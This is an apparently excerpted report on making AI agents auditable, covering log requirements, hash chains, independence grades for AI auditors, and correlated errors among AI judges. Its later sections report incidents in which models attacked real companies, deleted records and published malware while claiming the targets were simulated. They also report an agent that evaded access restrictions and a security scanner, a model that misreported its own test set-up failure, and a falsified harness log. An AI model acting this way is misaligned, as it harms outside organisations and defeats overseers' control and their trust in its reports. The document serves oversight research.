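A database query can test every payment only if the records are complete and unaltered, and agents often leave records that are neither. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out what an agent's records need to contain and distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal of establishing whether a system followed the rules and who was responsible if it did not. A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence to establish this. Auditing is reconstructing events from that evidence.

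### Five conditions

The framework has five conditions. This is the main measure for each:

| Condition | Auditor's question | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | What did the agent do? | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record |
| Coverage of the whole run | What happened around each action? | Share of the run's phases, such as retries and approvals, that an auditor can identify |
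| Checkable rules | Did the agent comply? | Share of rules that the record can settle either way |
| Traceable responsibility | Who was responsible? | Share of actions that an auditor can trace all the way back to whoever started them |
| Protected evidence | Can the auditor trust the record? | A four-step scale: no protection, append-only, hash-chained, signed |

Each condition also has a second measure. If a log lists every payment but leaves out the account numbers, an auditor cannot reconstruct any of the payments. Nian and colleagues therefore also measure how many of the necessary details the log includes for each recorded action. For coverage, they add up the length of the missing phases, because a log that lacks one phase in ten might lack a single step or a thousand.

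A run counts as auditable if it reaches a minimum score on the main measures and on these two additional ones. The organisation has to choose the minimums without guidance from the paper. The paper argues that an audit verdict would be incomplete or untrustworthy if any one of the five conditions were missing, but it doesn't prove that the five are enough.

### A payment with part of its history missing

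Suppose the invoice agent receives a bill for 7,200 euros. It first tries to pay an account that is not in the supplier file, and the payment system blocks the attempt. The agent tries again with the correct account, the finance manager approves, and the payment goes through. The log has one entry, which gives the supplier, account, amount and time, and the word "paid". This entry describes the payment well, but the log omits the blocked attempt and the approval, so it covers one of three relevant actions, or 33%.

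| Audit question | Can an auditor tell from the log? |
|---|---|
| How much did the agent pay, to which account, and when? | Yes |
| Was the account in the supplier file? | Yes, if the bank kept a copy of the file from that day |
| Did the payment need a person's approval? | Yes, because it was over 5,000 euros |
| Did a person approve it first? | No |
| Did the agent try to break a rule beforehand? | No |
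| Who was responsible? | Only in part, because the approver is missing |
| Has anyone changed the entry since? | Not unless the log has some protection |

An auditor who assumed that nothing else had happened would see a routine payment to the right account and miss the blocked attempt, which may be the only sign that someone sent the bank an invoice with a false account number. An auditor who took the missing approval as proof that nobody had approved the payment would report a violation that never occurred. The correct finding is that the log cannot show whether the payment met the approval rule, a result Nian and colleagues call "undecidable".

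They also prove that a record cannot settle a rule if the rule depends on a field missing from all the relevant entries. Checking the approval rule requires the amount, the approver and the time of approval. If the log has no field for approvals, it cannot show whether any of the 100 large payments in a month followed the rule, and recording a million more payments in the same format would not help. The same gap affects every other rule about approvals, such as a ban on approving one's own orders. If the bank has ten rules and four of them depend on approvals, the log can settle at most six, so it scores no more than 60% on the third condition.

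The bank can easily add the field before launch, but nobody can later recover approvals the software never recorded. Even with the field, a blank could mean either that nobody gave approval or that the software failed to record it. Nian and colleagues suggest explicitly marking the start and end of each phase, but regard this as an open problem.

### Samples and complete tests

Auditors sample because people cannot read every file, but samples often miss rare faults. Suppose 10 of the agent's 2,000 monthly payments are wrong. A random sample of 60 has a 97% chance of missing any given wrong payment, and about a 74% chance (0.97¹⁰) of missing all ten. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the auditor would need to examine about 520 payments, and would find only two or three of the ten on average.

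Software can check all 2,000, but the bank has to meet several requirements first:

- **Rules that a computer can apply.** "Pay only accounts in the supplier file" is one, but "pay only genuine invoices" is not.
- **The necessary fields in every record**, including those for blocked and abandoned attempts.
- **Evidence that no payment is missing**, since a query can only test the payments in front of it.
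- **Staff to investigate the exceptions.** If the software wrongly flagged 1% of payments, someone would have 20 false alarms a month to resolve.

The agent's own log cannot meet the third requirement. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), a follow-up to the framework, recommends checking entries in the log against a record that the agent does not write, and entries in that record against the log, as financial auditors do with a register. For the invoice agent, that record could be the payment system's ledger. An agent that edits documents or answers emails may have no such record unless the organisation creates one.

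Zhao also recommends defining a claim precisely before examining the records. The claim "A person approves every large payment" would need a policy version, a month, a list of the records that would settle it and who writes each one, and a rule for reaching a verdict. One large payment with no approval in a complete approval register contradicts the claim, but supporting it requires evidence that covers every large payment. If the bank lost an hour of the register, the auditor could not tell whether large payments that depended on that hour had been approved, and would report the lost records as a separate finding.

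The approval also has to match the payment. If the finance manager clicks "OK" in the agent's chat window, the agent's log shows that someone clicked, but not necessarily what they agreed to. A separate approval system could record the account and amount the manager approved, and an auditor could compare these with the ledger. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) similarly proposes using a certificate, issued by the system when it decides on each action, as the main evidence. Zhao's method is still untested beyond the paper's demonstration on invented records of an agent that sends emails.

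Sampling is still useful for questions that need judgement. The bank could check every payment against the supplier file, then have an auditor sample 60 of them and find out whether the goods arrived.

### Tamper-evident logs

A complete test is worth little if someone can quietly edit the records. The usual protection is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a piece of data, and it changes if anyone alters the data. In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

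hash 500 = H(hash 499, entry 500)

If someone changes payment 500 from 7,200 euros to 2,700, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. But someone who controls the whole log could make the change and recompute the hashes from that entry onward. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, therefore lets operators keep a copy of the latest hash in outside storage. Digital signatures, the top step of Nian and colleagues' scale, let outsiders check the entries without relying on the original system. Signing an old log protects it only from then on, because someone may already have changed it.

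A valid hash chain can still be incomplete, because if a crash destroys the last few entries, the remaining ones still match. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a service that rules on each action an agent proposes and saves its decision before returning it. In 70 runs, 65 with a deliberate fault such as a database crash or a full disk, the service returned 125,112 decisions, and each had exactly one matching record. Shaw then changed a setting so that the database confirmed records before it had safely stored them. Over five crashes, the service lost the records of seven decisions it had already returned, but the hash chain passed every check.

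The service's records list decisions, not completed actions. In the main test, 4,548 decisions arrived after the agent's software would have stopped waiting, so an agent set to refuse when that happens would not have acted on them. If the bank's auditors counted every "allow" as a payment, their total could be too high. They should also check what happens when no decision arrives. By default, the product Shaw tested lets the action go ahead and leaves a marker, which would be a poor choice for payments. Shaw ran everything on one laptop and did not test a dishonest operator.

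A chain also cannot reveal an action that never entered the log. *HANSARD* (2026), another design, numbers the entries at each point where it records an agent's activity, so a deleted entry leaves a gap. The numbering does not help if the agent acts through a route that nobody records.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the agent's harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. They then made one harness falsify its records as it wrote them, leaving out a reply from the model in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. The harness's hash chain was valid for all 28. Records can also be incomplete without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, left rejected tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 ordinary runs, and nothing in those records showed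 the omission.

Careful reading was a poor substitute for a second record. One AI reader flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the clean ones. Human readers, by majority vote among three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones.

Dai and colleagues did much better with a separate ledger of the messages between harness and model, the programs that ran and the files that changed. They compared it with the harness's record, using rules fixed in advance, and found 64 of 66 alterations with no false alarms on 84 clean records. On an earlier set, the exemptions they had planned left false alarms on 37 of 115 clean records, and they cut this to one by adding exemptions after reading the records. A bank should therefore expect to spend time adjusting such a check to its own software. The runs were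 coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the results may not carry over to an agent that runs all month.

### Three tests of the framework

Nian and colleagues tested three parts of their framework separately. They acknowledge that they built all the tools themselves and have not audited any agent from start to finish.

A program called Agent Audit scanned the code of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, without running it. It reported 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Nian and colleagues reason that a project without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This evidence is indirect, because a tool with a security flaw can still keep a good log. Many of the findings may also be false alarms, since only 134 were in the highest confidence group. When a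 later version scanned OpenClaw, a personal assistant, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms, mostly because the program had flagged permissions that OpenClaw's developers intended.

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents a tool that intercepts each of an agent's actions before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person, and writes a signed, hash-chained record. In a test, the tool blocked all 48 attacks the researchers had prepared and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. Even if the 48 attacks had been a random sample of real ones, this result would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%.

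The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of actions were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the delay. With one check per payment, the invoice agent would lose about 17 seconds a month. Shaw's service took a median of 32 milliseconds without any faults and could handle about 58 decisions a second for one customer. At that rate, it could check a month of the bank's payments in 35 seconds. Shaw's result comes from a different system on a different machine, so it doesn't replicate the 8.3 milliseconds, but it supports the claim that such checks are fast enough for many agents.

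**Tracing responsibility without logs.** In the third test, several agents had worked together and only their text survived. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, gave each agent a secret statistical pattern in its choice of words, which an auditor with the right keys could detect. With the agents' names in the transcripts, the researchers' methods identified the agent responsible for a failure in 33 to 54% of cases. With the names removed, the same methods identified it in 0 to 4.2% of cases without the patterns and 21.5 to 24.5% with them.

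This is an improvement, but the auditor would still fail to identify the right agent more than three-quarters of the time. The method also requires every agent to carry its pattern from the start, and heavy rewriting of the text weakens the pattern. It would be of little use for the invoice agent, because a bank transfer contains almost no text in which to hide a pattern.

### Privacy, storage and missing reasons

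A fuller log contains more personal data, and a second ledger may duplicate it. Nian and colleagues accept that detailed records can conflict with the duty under data protection law to collect no more data than necessary, but they do not work out a solution. Zhao would limit the second ledger to the fields the audit rule needs.

*aiAuthZ* offers a partial answer with software that erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their hashes and the decisions, so the chain remains valid. An auditor could still confirm that the system had allowed a payment two years ago, but could no longer check the account number. The bank should therefore finish its audit before it erases the contents. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require organisations to keep the logs of high-risk systems such as the loan scorer for at least six months. A bank that audited once a year but kept the logs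 for only six months would have lost half the year's records by each audit.

Storage is a smaller problem for an agent like this one. Dai and colleagues' ledger needed 1.08 times as much space as the records it checked, but it took up 2.78 times as much because some harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step. If each payment generated 200 kilobytes of records, a month's records would take up 400 megabytes and the ledger, at the higher ratio, about 1.1 gigabytes. An agent that performs millions of actions a day would be much more expensive to record.

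Logs also record what an agent did better than why it did it. Nian and colleagues limit their framework to rules that a computer can check, which excludes rules such as "do not disclose information that could identify the customer". An auditor might see that the invoice agent matched a bill to the wrong order, but not whether it misread the number or followed an instruction hidden in the invoice. If the log includes the full invoice, the auditor can at least look for such an instruction.

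Many agents write out their reasoning, but the text only shows what the model wrote. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, when the harness had added an invented sentence to the record, one AI reader quoted it as the agent's own report in all 14 cases. Similarly, a recorded approval does not prove that the finance manager read the invoice.

### The Auditability Card

Nian and colleagues propose that developers publish an Auditability Card, a short form with one question for each condition and a sixth about missing logs. Here is how the bank might complete it for the invoice agent after fixing the gaps in the earlier example:

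| Question on the card | Answer for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | Every attempted payment, with the account, amount, time and result |
| Which phases does the record cover? | Attempts, blocks, retries, approvals and payments |
| Which rules can an auditor check automatically? | Supplier accounts, payment limits and approvals, but not whether an invoice is genuine |
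| How far back can an auditor trace responsibility? | To the approver and the staff member who placed the order |
| What protects the record? | Signed, hash-chained entries, with the latest hash stored outside the system |
| What happens if logs are missing? | The payment ledger still shows the payments, but not the blocked attempts |

The card would be most useful to a bank that buys its agent, since providers publish so little about safety. But it contains only what the provider chooses to claim, and a provider could answer by naming its logging products. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tested how misleading such an answer can be on 64 artificial cases, many with deliberately damaged records. Accepting any trace of the agent's activity as sufficient evidence overrated the records in 75% of cases, and accepting any ledger did so in 50%. Solozobov's own method, which checks for each piece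 of information separately, never overrated the records, but its average accuracy was only 56%.

A buyer can run a more direct test before signing the contract. The bank could have the agent attempt a payment to a forbidden account, correct the account, get a person's approval and pay. It could then check whether an auditor who did not watch the test can reconstruct all four steps from the log.

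## How independent an AI auditor can be

An agent that makes thousands of payments leaves more records than people can read, so organisations have begun to use AI agents to audit other AI systems. If the bank's auditors ran a second agent on the same language model as the invoice agent, both might misread an invoice in the same way, a problem that older rules on independence did not anticipate. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes a way to grade how independent such an audit is.

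### Three scales

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three scales:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the audited system | Who could have altered the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators, who review themselves | The same model version, instructions and tools | The agent, because the evidence is its own account |
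| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Tools, guardrails or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or the provider, who hold the logs |
| 2 | An outside organisation that the audited one pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, by inventing records before anyone signs them |
| 3 | Someone whom a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays | No AI components, and fixed-rule software does the most important checks | Only someone who breaks into the secure hardware that produces the records |

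The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three scores. If the bank's internal auditors used the invoice agent's model and relied on the provider's ordinary logs, the audit would score 1, 0 and 1, so its overall grade would be 0. If a vendor won't disclose which model it uses, the audit can score no higher than 1 for shared components. A named person has to sign the opinion, whatever the grade.

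The scale for control doesn't quite fit internal audit, because auditors who report to the board work in the same organisation as the team they examine but in a different reporting line. Ghanem and Al-Bander give them a 1.

The evidence scale also measures only whether someone could have changed a record, not how much the record covers. The company Certisyn applied the scales to its own register of 3,413 web addresses and had to exclude 82 because its software might have read only part of each page. In 74 of these cases, the software had stopped exactly at its size limit. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to include a statement of what it covers.

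### What ISO/IEC 42006 asks of certification bodies

Existing rules mostly concern who controls the auditor. The international standard ISO/IEC 42006 applies to the outside bodies that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. ISO (2025) describes it as adding AI-specific requirements to the general standard for certification bodies. The standard, published in July 2025, covers conflicts of interest, the technical competence of staff, outsourcing, confidentiality and complaints, and an annex sets requirements for how long an audit should take (ISO/IEC, 2025). BSI, the UK's national standards body, presented the standard as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers.

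According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the standard covers impartiality but not shared components or the integrity of evidence. A certification body with no financial ties to the bank could therefore use the bank's own model to read logs that the bank can edit. They find the same gap in New York City's Local Law 144, which defines an independent auditor only by the auditor's relationships. UK government guidance from September 2026 recommends testing by people "independent from the AI project team" but does not specify how independent they should be.

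### When the auditor and the agent miss the same fault

Suppose the agent misses a fault with probability p, and the auditor has the same miss rate. If their misses are independent, both miss the fault with probability p². If their misses are correlated, the probability is higher. The covariance of the two misses is the probability that both occur minus p². The correlation, ρ, is the covariance divided by p(1 − p), which is the variance of a yes-or-no event with probability p. Rearranging gives:

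chance that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Dividing this by p gives the chance that the auditor misses a fault the agent has already missed. The auditor therefore catches a share of (1 − p)(1 − ρ) of the agent's misses. Here are the results when each misses 20% of faults:

| Correlation (ρ) | Both miss | Share of the agent's misses that the auditor catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
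| 1 | 20% | 0% |

In all three rows, the auditor finds 80% of all faults, but at a correlation of 1 they are the ones the agent had already found.

Adding more auditors helps less than one might expect. The average verdict of n auditors has a variance of p(1 − p)/n when they are independent, and correlation multiplies this by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The number of independent auditors that would give an equally reliable average is therefore:

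effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.5, five auditors are equivalent to 5 ÷ 3 = 1.67 independent ones. As the number of auditors grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so at 0.5 it never exceeds two.

This formula describes the reliability of an average, not the chance that every auditor misses a fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander report a replication by Taiko Toeda that shows how much that chance can vary. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of faults and the correlation between any two reviewers' misses is 0.44. If every reviewer misses certain faults, as might happen if a hidden instruction deceived every copy of a model, nine reviewers could all miss 4.64% of faults. If faults instead vary in difficulty, the figure could be 0.94%. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases using data on pairs of reviewers, so they would have to test panels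 of three or more.

### The 5.9% result

Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate what different audits of a purchasing agent would find by multiplying the chance that the auditor catches a fault the agent missed by the chance that the audit team reports it. If the records cannot show the fault, the result is zero.

For a conventional internal audit, they assume that the agent and the auditor each miss 10% of faults, and that 90% of the auditor's misses have a cause it shares with the agent. This implies a correlation of 0.89 between their misses, so the auditor catches about 9.9% of the faults the agent misses (0.9 × 0.11). They also assume that an internal team reports 60% of what it catches, so it reports about 5.9% of the faults the agent misses (0.6 × 9.9%).

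The table gives the model's results for five audits and three kinds of fault:

| Audit | Three grades | Hidden instruction in a supplier's note | Duplicate invoice | Altered log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model, tamper-evident logs | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90.0% |
| Internal team, no shared AI components, records from secure hardware | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
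| Regulator's auditor, no shared AI components, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 85.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Outside firm, another vendor's model, tamper-evident logs | 2, 2, 2 | 45.8% | 45.8% | 90.0% |

Ghanem and Al-Bander chose these inputs rather than measuring them in an audit. When they vary the proportion of misses that are shared from 80% to 95% and the reporting rate from 40% to 80%, the 5.9% figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. They warn against quoting such figures as detection rates for real systems. The zero for altered logs is more robust, but only because the model assumes that ordinary logs show no sign of editing.

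The model also leaves out anything the human auditors find, so 5.9% is the second agent's contribution, not the whole audit department's. It has no penalty for false alarms either, so an auditing agent that flagged every payment would count as catching every fault, even though it would be useless to the bank.

### Measured correlation between AI judges

The best measurements of correlation come from AI judges, which are language models that grade or classify text. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer from 100 people counted as correct for each of the 1,000 sentence pairs.

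The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391)). Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong roughly 0.02% of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and reduced the equivalent number of independent judges to 1.94.

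These results support the general warning about AI auditors, but they fit poorly with the scale of shared components. Pairs of judges from the same family had a correlation of about 0.436, compared with 0.389 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. Using a second model from another company made much less difference than Ghanem and Al-Bander assume.

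The difference could change what the bank should do. In their model, an internal team with no shared AI components finds nearly six times as many hidden instructions as an outside firm that uses the agent's model. With Kohli's correlations and a 10% miss rate, an auditor from the same family would catch 51% of the agent's misses, and one from another family 55%. Their model also assumes that an internal team reports 60% of what it catches and an outside firm 90%. At those rates, an internal team using another vendor's model would report 33% of the agent's misses, and an outside firm using a same-family model would report 46%. Changing who controls the auditor would then matter more than changing the vendor.

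This calculation has weaknesses. Kohli's same-family pairs were different models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and two copies of one model would probably be more alike. The judges are no longer the newest models, and they classified sentences instead of examining payments. Kohli also did not test fixed-rule software, which can find every exact duplicate, including those the language models miss.

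The bank could measure the correlation for its own agents by planting 200 faults in copies of old invoices. If the invoice agent and the auditing agent each missed 40 faults, including 24 that both missed, the chance of both missing a given fault would be 12% and the correlation would be 0.5. Even with 200 faults, the correlation estimate would have a margin of error of about 0.15 either way.

### Models that prefer their own work

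An AI auditor may also be too lenient with text like its own. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a November report from the research group Epoch AI, six models attempted tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work.

The comparison with better work matters because earlier tests often confused bias with good judgement. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model much stronger than its rival can be right to prefer its own answer every time. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) likewise argues that researchers need reliable correct answers to separate bias from a justified preference. Epoch's result is harder to explain as a justified preference, although it comes from one organisation's tasks and standards.

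The bias seems to be stronger when a model recognises its own writing. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measures self-preference as a ratio, with values above 1 indicating bias. On coding tasks, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that the judge correctly identified as its own. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes increased it.

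For the invoice agent, the risk is greatest where the auditor judges an explanation. If the agent writes that a mismatch is "a normal rounding difference", an auditor built on the same model may accept this too readily. The bias matters much less when the auditor only compares two account numbers.

Epoch's other tests are a good reason to give an agent's own account the lowest evidence grade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra limited the length of the tested models' answers so tightly that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. An auditor who read only that report would not learn that the set-up was at fault.

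### Should the lowest grade decide?

Ghanem and Al-Bander use the lowest grade as the overall grade because someone who wants an undeserved clean opinion needs to defeat only one safeguard. For example, a fraudster who can rewrite the log can mislead even a fully independent auditor.

They tested this rule on all 64 combinations of grades, comparing each overall score with the model's detection rate for the fault the audit was least likely to find. Averaging the three grades overstated the protection in 92.2% of combinations, using the lowest grade did so in 26.6%, and multiplying the grades did so in 15.6%. Multiplying also ranked the combinations slightly better than using the lowest grade, but it understated the protection more often (34.4% of combinations, against 23.4% for the lowest grade). Under these assumptions, averaging is clearly a poor choice, and the main reason to prefer the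 lowest grade to multiplication is that it is easier to understand.

The case against averaging depends partly on assuming that self-review contributes nothing. When Ghanem and Al-Bander instead assumed that self-reviewers report 20% of what they catch, the average grade ranked the combinations better than the lowest grade did.

The rule can also put audits in the wrong order. In the table of five audits, the internal team with grades of 1, 3 and 3 gets an overall 1, and the outside firm with three 2s gets a 2. Yet the internal team finds more hidden instructions and duplicate invoices, though fewer altered logs. This can happen because a 1 for control and a 1 for evidence do not represent equal amounts of protection. Merging two levels on one scale would also change some audits' overall grades, even if the auditors worked exactly as before.

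A bank should therefore ask for all three grades. A grade of 0 is a good reason to find out what the audit cannot detect. To choose between a 1 and a 2, though, the bank needs to know which faults worry it most. If it mainly fears duplicate payments, the regulator's auditor with ordinary logs would do very well, despite an overall grade of 1.

### Whether a human re-check restores independence

An organisation might argue that shared components don't matter as long as a person checks the AI auditor's work. This argument has considerable merit, because an instruction hidden in an invoice won't control a person who compares the invoice with the order. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept that a person who repeats a check shares no AI components with the agent.

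Kohli's data offer some support. Ten human labels per item were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent labels, while the nine AI judges were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5. However, Kohli drew the human labels at random from the same 100 people whose majority defined the correct answer, and treated those people as interchangeable. The comparison also doesn't measure how much people's errors resemble an AI system's, only how much they resemble one another's.

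People and AI systems can still find the same cases hard. In a 1986 experiment that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, Knight and Leveson examined 27 versions of a program, which people had written independently to the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

A larger problem is that the person may see only the payments the auditing agent flags. Suppose the invoice agent makes ten wrong payments in a month, and an auditing agent on the same model catches 9.9% of them, or about one. The person would never see the other nine, even if they judged the flagged one perfectly. Reviewing a random sample of payments would let the person check independently of the auditing agent, but would probably miss faults this rare.

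A human re-check also cannot recover evidence that is missing from the log. If someone has removed a blocked payment attempt, a person reading the log will miss it just as the AI auditor did. Merely signing the AI auditor's report adds even less than re-checking it, as with the students who submitted nearly all their AI-drafted audit reports unchanged.

A human re-check therefore restores independence only for the payments that the person examines from the original documents, preferably before seeing the AI's verdict.

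## What incident reports show about audits of agents

Researchers who plant a flaw in a model decide in advance what can go wrong, but real incidents also include failures that nobody thought to test for. In September 2026, Anthropic described four such incidents involving its own models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

### Four security tests that reached real systems

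All four incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve hidden information. Before releasing a model, Anthropic runs these exercises to learn how well the model can hack, so the company switches off the filters that normally block such work. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but not which systems were part of the exercise. The machines did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the exercises.

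| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
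| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public code library, from which 15 outside systems installed it | Repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation and continued |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's systems | Eventually concluded that the company was real and stopped |

Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, so there were seven runs in all, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. No person approved the individual steps. The models were supposed to be confined to a sealed test network, but they could reach the whole internet.

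### How Anthropic found the incidents

Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed the incidents at the time. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic found three incidents the next day, the earliest from April. The affected organisations had not detected the intrusions either. The code library's security systems had removed the malicious software after about an hour, but nobody traced it to Anthropic.

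Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it searched. A random 1% sample would have had a 94% chance (0.99⁶) of missing all six, and a 10% sample would have had a 53% chance.

The July search covered every run that Anthropic believed could have reached the internet, but the list of runs was incomplete. In August, while collecting transcripts for the testing group METR, staff found another set of runs with internet access. One of them contained the fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The July search could not have found it because the run was not on the list. Checking the entries in Canada's AI register has the same limitation, since it cannot reveal a system that is missing from the register.

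Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding all four again is reassuring, but a method that caught only 47% of such incidents would still do so about 5% of the time (0.47⁴). The reviewer also came from the same family of models as the systems under review, so it may have missed some of the same problems they would.

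### What the transcripts could establish

The transcripts included each model's actions and written reasoning, so investigators could reconstruct what it had done, but they had more trouble establishing why. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It said the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. By September, Anthropic had withdrawn this explanation and acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements.

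Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents partly because of experiments in which staff restarted Mythos 5 at various points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. With clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and to recklessness in pursuit of a task.

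The experiments also weakened the most encouraging finding from July, that the research model had stopped on its own. When staff restarted that model, it usually continued the attack. An auditor who had seen only the original run could easily have concluded that the model would reliably stop itself.

One of Anthropic's newer AI monitors made much the same mistake as the company's July report. In a test on the three incidents Anthropic had studied in depth, the monitor missed the one involving Mythos 5 because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic found that its live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught this kind of behaviour reliably. The missed incident is a practical reason to treat an agent's own account as the weakest kind of evidence, although Anthropic was testing its own monitors and already knew what they should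 find.

### Checks that could have prevented them

The simplest control test would have been to try to reach the internet from inside each exercise before starting it. A sealed network would have prevented the incidents, so the exercise's design was adequate, but nobody had checked that the network was sealed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes new rules that require outside testers to verify that the network is sealed before every evaluation.

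Under the same rules, testers must state which systems are in scope and phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". The old prompts instead made a false claim about the environment, which gave the models a reason to dismiss evidence that their targets were real. An instruction is clearer, but a model can still disobey it, so Anthropic also requires live monitoring that can end a run.

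An assessor could also have asked what the agent would do if it could not complete its task. Some of the models looked for other targets when they could not reach the fictional one. Anthropic had reported milder forms of recklessness in its earlier models, but it had never tested a model on an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. Its testers must now confirm that every exercise is solvable. A bank could test this in its invoice agent by giving it an urgent bill with no matching order while the approver is away. The agent should stop and report the problem instead of finding another way to pay.

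Anthropic has since added an exercise of this kind to its tests. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, but only after stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is unsure how well these figures predict behaviour on real systems, but 30% is far too high for a company to rely on the models' judgement alone.

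### An agent that published its work

Agents can also exceed their instructions in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work unaided for long periods and used by a limited number of staff. One task was to find a faster way to train a small language model, using a public benchmark, and to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service. The benchmark's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The agent followed those instead, spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access, and published its work there.

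OpenAI credits limited access and monitoring for its discovery of such problems, but does not explain how it noticed this one. It quickly withdrew the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. An assessment that asked about reversibility should have identified publication as an action to block outright or allow only with a person's approval.

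A control test could have covered the conflict between instructions. Testers could give an agent a document that contradicts its user and see which it follows. For the invoice agent, the document might be a bill that demands immediate payment when the bank's rule is to hold all payments until the end of the day.

In another task, the same model tried to obtain other participants' private solutions and deliberately worked around a security scanner that had blocked it. The model described its actions in comments to the user, so the record was clear. The scanner failed because it checked each action separately. The invoice agent's approval limit fails for the same reason when a supplier splits a bill.

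OpenAI paused access to the model and used these failures to write new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, though it gives no numbers. It then restored limited access.

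OpenAI rated all the actions that the safeguards missed as low in severity. In one of them, the agent issued a command that would have shut down every program it had permission to stop in its part of the computing cluster, but the command timed out before it took effect. The low rating may be right if no important work was running there, but the timeout doesn't justify it, because a lucky escape doesn't make the potential failure any less severe.

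### Two break-outs during OpenAI's research

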